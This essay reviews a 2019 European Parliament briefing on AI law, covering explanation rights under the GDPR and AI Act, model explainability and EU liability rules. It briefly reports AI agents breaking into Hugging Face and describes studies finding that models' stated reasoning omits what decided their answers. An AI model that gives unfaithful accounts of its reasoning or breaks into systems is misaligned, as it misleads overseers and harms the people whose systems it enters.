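Kritikos asked legislators to balance the GDPR against the Trade Secrets Directive. The two laws already gave some guidance in 2019. A recital in the directive preserves people's right of access to their personal data, and a recital in the GDPR protects trade secrets but adds that this protection should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". Neither specifies who should strike the balance. The CJEU has ruled that a company claiming a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could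 not keep a law that normally denied access if it would compromise a business secret.

This division of labour is sensible because an official or judge can compare the explanation with the real method without giving the method to a competitor, but it is slow. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court does not decide the underlying dispute, so the case returned to Vienna more than five years after CK had won her first judgment. Few people would pursue a dispute over a small phone contract for that long.

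### Explanations and logs under the AI Act

The GDPR's rule still applies only when a decision is fully automated or largely determined by an automated score. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice, as when an employer uses software to rank applicants and then personally selects one. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this right, and the Parliament secured it in the negotiations.

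The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right has several limits:

- it covers only the sensitive uses in Annex III, and not critical infrastructure;
- the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights;
- EU or national law can provide exceptions;
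- it applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

The duty falls on the deployer, which may know little about how the system works. The SCHUFA judgment dealt with this problem by treating the agency's score as a decision. The AI Act instead requires the provider to give deployers instructions that help them interpret the output. An employer can pass on those instructions and describe how it used the ranking, but may be unable to explain why the software ranked one applicant below another.

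It is also unclear when people can first rely on Article 86. The 2026 amendment postponed Chapter III's rules for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept the general start date of 2 August 2026. Read literally, the right appears to apply already. But the rule that defines high-risk systems does not apply to Annex III uses until 2 December 2027, so a company could argue that it need not explain its decisions before then.

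Article 12 is the nearest equivalent to Kritikos's "black box". It requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and deployers can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Like the other core duties for high-risk systems, it applies from December 2027 or August 2028. The requirements are most specific for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

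For other systems, Article 12 does not require a record of "the logic that contributed to its decisions", which the briefing recommended. A log might record that version 3.1 of a program scored an applicant at 10:42, without recording why the score was low. That would still help to establish which version the company used, which published code cannot do. But the Act does not give applicants a right to see the log, and companies generally have to keep it for only six months, whereas the authority in Hesse took more than nineteen months to decide OQ's complaint.

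### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act and to the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, but the EU has adopted only the AI Act amendment. The new Article 22 of the GDPR would set out when companies may take fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. A lender could then automate its refusals with less legal risk. The proposal would keep the right to information in Article 15, so the Dun & Bradstreet judgment would probably still apply.

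The governments of the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Before negotiations can begin, the Parliament still has to agree its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected it to do in February 2027. This may take longer, because divisions within the Parliament's largest group had paused its talks, according to *Digital Omnibus*, published by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv in December 2026. In November, a coalition that included the French human rights league was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

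The same proposal relates to both of Kritikos's concerns about data. The Commission wanted to establish that data are not necessarily personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states rejected this and kept the existing definition. If Kritikos is correct that AI makes identification easier, they were right to do so, because a narrower definition would remove protection from the data that are becoming more revealing. They were more accommodating about the demand for data. Rudl reports that their position would let companies train AI on personal data without consent where they have a "legitimate interest", although people could object.

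### How far computations can be explained

Kritikos's most ambitious demand, copied from the 2017 resolution, is that engineers always be able to explain an AI system's computations in terms people can understand. This is realistic for a simple credit model. If the model adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, the company can state exactly how each item affected the total. A large language model, which generates text, passes its input through billions of numerical values, and that calculation can't be reduced to a short list of reasons.

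Such a model can explain its answer fluently, but the explanation may not be faithful to what caused the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. The percentages are dated, since newer models have replaced both, but the experiment shows that convincing reasoning can leave out the factor that decided the answer.

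Looking inside a model gives better evidence of how it reached an answer, but not yet a complete account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a smaller model added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another determined its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers estimated that their tools gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

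The word "always" therefore makes the demand stricter than engineers could meet for large models in 2025. If the demand were a condition of use, it would keep such models out of lending and recruitment until the science improved. That policy is defensible for serious decisions, but Kritikos presents the demand as a principle of transparency and does not discuss what it would rule out.

The CJEU requires less, and its standard is easier to test. A lender can change an applicant's income and run the system again to see whether the result changes, without understanding every internal step. However, many different changes might reverse a refusal, and a lender could mention missed payments while omitting that a different postcode would also have reversed the decision. A language model may also give different answers to the same application, so a single rerun proves little. An authority can still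 rerun these tests itself if the company has kept the version of the system that made the decision.

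## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Kritikos expects learning systems to make harm harder to foresee and to trace to anyone. He writes that civil law will have to treat AI differently and "possibly depart from its traditional liability theories", among which he names product liability, negligence and strict liability.

### The three theories

In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A care home that ignores a robot's warning light may be negligent.

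Under strict liability, someone who creates certain risks must pay for the resulting harm even if they were careful, so the victim doesn't need to prove fault. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) gives cars, hazardous activities and animals as examples from national laws.

The EU has had product liability, a form of strict liability for manufacturers, since 1985. The victim must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

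Machines that learn cause different problems for each theory of liability. Foreseeability matters most in negligence, since a court will rarely blame a company for behaviour that no careful engineer could have predicted. Causation matters in all three theories, and if a robot changes through both updates and its own experience, the victim may be unable to show which change led to the injury, or whether the robot was already defective when it left the factory.

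Kritikos does not separate these problems, which makes the difficulty look more general than it is. He also does not explain why the law should depart from strict liability, which already covers things their owners cannot fully control, such as animals.

The briefing calls for a "proportionate civil liability regime" that clearly divides responsibility among designers, manufacturers, service providers and end users, but it does not suggest how to divide it. It also raises, without answering, the question of whether the manufacturer or the people who carry out the plan should be responsible when an AI system proposes a harmful one. This question would arise, for example, if a doctor followed a program's bad treatment plan.

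### Insurance, a fund and electronic personality

For possible solutions, Kritikos turns to the 2017 robotics resolution, whose paragraph 59 lists several options:

- compulsory insurance, which producers or owners would buy, as car owners do;
- a compensation fund, whose contributors might receive limited liability in return;
- a number in an EU register that links each robot to its fund, so that anyone could look up the contributors and the limits of cover;
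- in the long run, electronic personality for the most sophisticated robots, which would themselves be responsible for "making good any damage they may cause".

According to Kritikos, the resolution "proposed" the first three and "suggested" the last. In paragraph 59, the European Parliament only asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" them. The annex does recommend establishing insurance and the fund, but not electronic personality.

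Paragraph 56, which the briefing omits, says that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It would also make liability depend on the robot's autonomy and training, so the longer someone had trained a robot, the greater their responsibility would be.

Kritikos gives two arguments for legal personality: it could "restore the chain of causation and limit the liability of the owner". If nobody can trace a robot's action to a person, the law could treat the robot as the party that caused the harm. The owner would then risk only a limited sum, much as a company's shareholder does.

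Neither argument helps a victim unless the robot has money. Someone would have to pay into a fund or buy insurance for it, and the victim could then claim from the fund or the insurer even if the robot were not a legal person. Limited liability would also leave the victim to bear any damage that exceeds the fund.

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission in March 2018 opposing electronic personality, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). The following month, Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics supported the letter, which called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

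The line about "overvaluation" that Kritikos quotes is part of the letter's technical argument. According to Gizmodo, the experts disputed the premise that nobody could prove liability once machines learned for themselves.

Opponents of legal personhood for robots reject three existing models for it. They argue that a robot with the status of a natural person would have human rights, including a right to dignity. A company is a legal person, but people direct it and act for it, and a trust also depends on a human trustee.

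The technical argument is the stronger one. Legislators could create a fourth status that carried duties and an insurance policy but no rights, and the resolution's phrase "specific legal status" leaves room for that. But they would have no reason to do so if victims can still find a responsible human or company.

The letter also criticised the Parliament for a firmer proposal than it had made. Mady Delvaux, who wrote the report behind the resolution, replied that it only asked the Commission to study the idea, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. She herself preferred to hold responsible whoever was best placed to prevent the risk.

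Kritikos reports both sides without choosing, but in his concluding remarks he wants legislators to ensure that organisations using AI "remain legally responsible for any damage caused". That is hard to reconcile with limiting the owner's liability. It is also a rather traditional position, although he has just suggested departing from the traditional theories.

### From expert report to directive

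In November 2019 a European Commission expert group published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. It found that AI systems did not need legal personality and recommended strict liability for people who operate technology that exposes the public to increased risk.

The Parliament took a similar position on 20 October 2020 in a second legislative-initiative resolution, 2020/2014(INL), which passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Members saw "no need for a complete revision of the well-functioning liability regimes" and called only for specific adjustments. They considered legal personality for AI systems unnecessary because harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. The preamble lists STOA's 2016 briefing on robotics but not Kritikos's 2019 briefing.

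The European Parliament focused on operators, whom it compared to car owners. A "frontend" operator has some control over the risk of using a system and benefits from its use. A "backend" operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable for harm to life, health and property, as the law firm CMS explains in *Regulating high-risk AI*. An annex would list those systems, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months.

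The Commission did not follow this plan. In 2022 it proposed a new product liability directive and an AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have kept fault as the basis of a claim but made evidence easier to obtain. It would also have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output.

The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed the national governments, citing "a big reluctance by the Council". Both explanations may be correct, since a proposal with little support from governments is easy to drop.

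The product liability proposal became law in 2024 as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It treats software, including cloud-based AI systems, as a product and software developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. According to one recital, liability without fault ["remains the sole means"](#) of fairly sharing the risks of modern production.

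The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier products. The original text set the cutoff at 9 December, which would have left products first sold on that day under neither directive. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

Member states must also write the new rules into national law by 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Until Austria adopts the rules into its own law, victims there will struggle to use them against a company, because a directive binds states and does not by itself impose duties on private parties.

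### A care robot injures a patient

Suppose a care home buys a robot that lifts patients out of bed and learns from experience how firmly to hold each one. The manufacturer installs an update. A week later, the robot grips a patient too hard and breaks her wrist. The cause could be either the update or what the robot had learned.

| Rules | Who would pay | What the patient would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
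| 1985 directive | The manufacturer | Her injury, a defect, and the link between them |
| 2017 fund idea | The robot's insurer, or the fund if there was no insurance | Under strict liability, her injury and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it |
| 2020 proposal | The care home as operator, and possibly a backend operator | If the robot was on the high-risk list, her injury and that the robot's operation caused it |
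| 2024 directive | The manufacturer | Her injury, a defect and the link, but a court may presume the last two |

Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer has a good defence if it can show that the defect probably arose after it sold the robot. A defect introduced by an update fits that description well. The patient could reply that the robot was defective from the start, because its design allowed software to make its grip dangerously strong. If that argument failed, she would have to prove negligence by the care home or the manufacturer under national law.

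The European Parliament never settled how a claim would work under the seemingly generous 2017 proposal. It asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which focuses on the person best able to reduce the risk. That choice would determine what an injured patient had to prove. Members insisted that the patient should not receive less compensation merely because a machine had caused the injury.

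Under the 2020 proposal, if care robots were on the list of high-risk systems, the patient could claim from the care home without proving a defect or anyone's fault. Otherwise, liability would depend on fault, although the home would have to show that it had taken proper care. The home might therefore pay for a mistake in software that it could not inspect, and then have to recover the money from others who controlled the risk. This makes it easier for the patient to know whom to claim from, but a small care home would need good insurance.

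The European Union's 2024 directive removes the defence based on timing. A robot stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and the manufacturer remains liable for defects that its software causes during that time. According to a recital in the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour through learning also "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

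The patient also gets help with evidence. Once she has made a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. The court must presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the robot obviously malfunctioned, or if the robot failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such an injury. If the law requires the robot to keep a log, a missing log can count as such a failure.

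If the case is still too complex for her to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it cannot exclude its liability by contract.

The injured person could still lose if the manufacturer proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the robot was under its control. Manufacturers may find this defence attractive when a robot learns unpredictably, though countries can restrict it. All that remains of the 2017 fund is a provision in the directive that allows national compensation schemes but does not require them, so she may get nothing if the manufacturer is bankrupt.

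Which rules apply also depends on the date of sale. A robot sold in November 2026 normally stays under the 1985 directive even if it injures someone in 2028. However, a recital treats a product as newly supplied when an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. A large enough update might therefore bring an older robot under the new rules, though courts will have to decide how large it must be.

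### The October 2026 debate

On 22 October 2026 the Parliament debated AI governance, and the parties that usually support the Commission's president split over liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, who has to pay for the damage. Stanciuc reports that she wants a new liability act to also cover the testing and development of AI.

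Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules. She argued that Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape global rules, and Soares reports that she worried European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. According to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had also said that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

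The centre-right was divided. Axel Voss, a German conservative, included liability requirements in his proposal for an international inspection regime. He had also written the Parliament's 2020 report on liability, according to Wired-Gov's *AI rules*.

Kokalari's worry about costs is reasonable, but the AI Act is not a substitute for a liability law. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, pointed out that its fines punish companies without compensating victims. Síkela's better answer was that the new product liability directive addresses part of the problem. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files.

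The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), and the directive would not change that. A loan applicant rejected by a biased model would also need another legal basis for a claim, such as the GDPR.

Van Sparrentak's point about testing shows another gap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company in that position cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that it had not placed the system on the market or put it into service.

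Reviving the proposed AI Liability Directive would only partly fill these gaps. The directive would have made negligence easier to prove, but victims would still have had to prove fault. The Greens' request for an act that covers testing is therefore more ambitious than the Socialists' request to revive the directive.

### What became of the old theories

Kritikos was right that civil law would have to treat AI differently. The EU had to decide whether software was a product, make manufacturers liable for later updates and learning, and make claims about opaque systems easier to prove. His concern about causation anticipated the change in proof quite well.

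The EU kept to traditional theories of liability, extending product liability and leaving negligence to national law. The Parliament stopped supporting electronic personality, the most radical option in the briefing, within two years of the briefing's publication. Even the 2020 plan for operators, which never became law, applied a familiar form of strict liability to a new risk.

Because he wrote "possibly", his prediction was too tentative to be refuted. It was still poor guidance for members, because he questioned whole theories when the problems were in particular rules about products, timing and proof.

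Courts have not yet tested the new rules. If judges often accept that nobody could have discovered a learning system's defect, product liability will fail in the cases that worried Kritikos most. The survival of negligence law is weaker evidence against him, because the attempt to adapt it to AI collapsed when governments and the Parliament could not agree, and nobody had shown that the old rules worked well enough unchanged.
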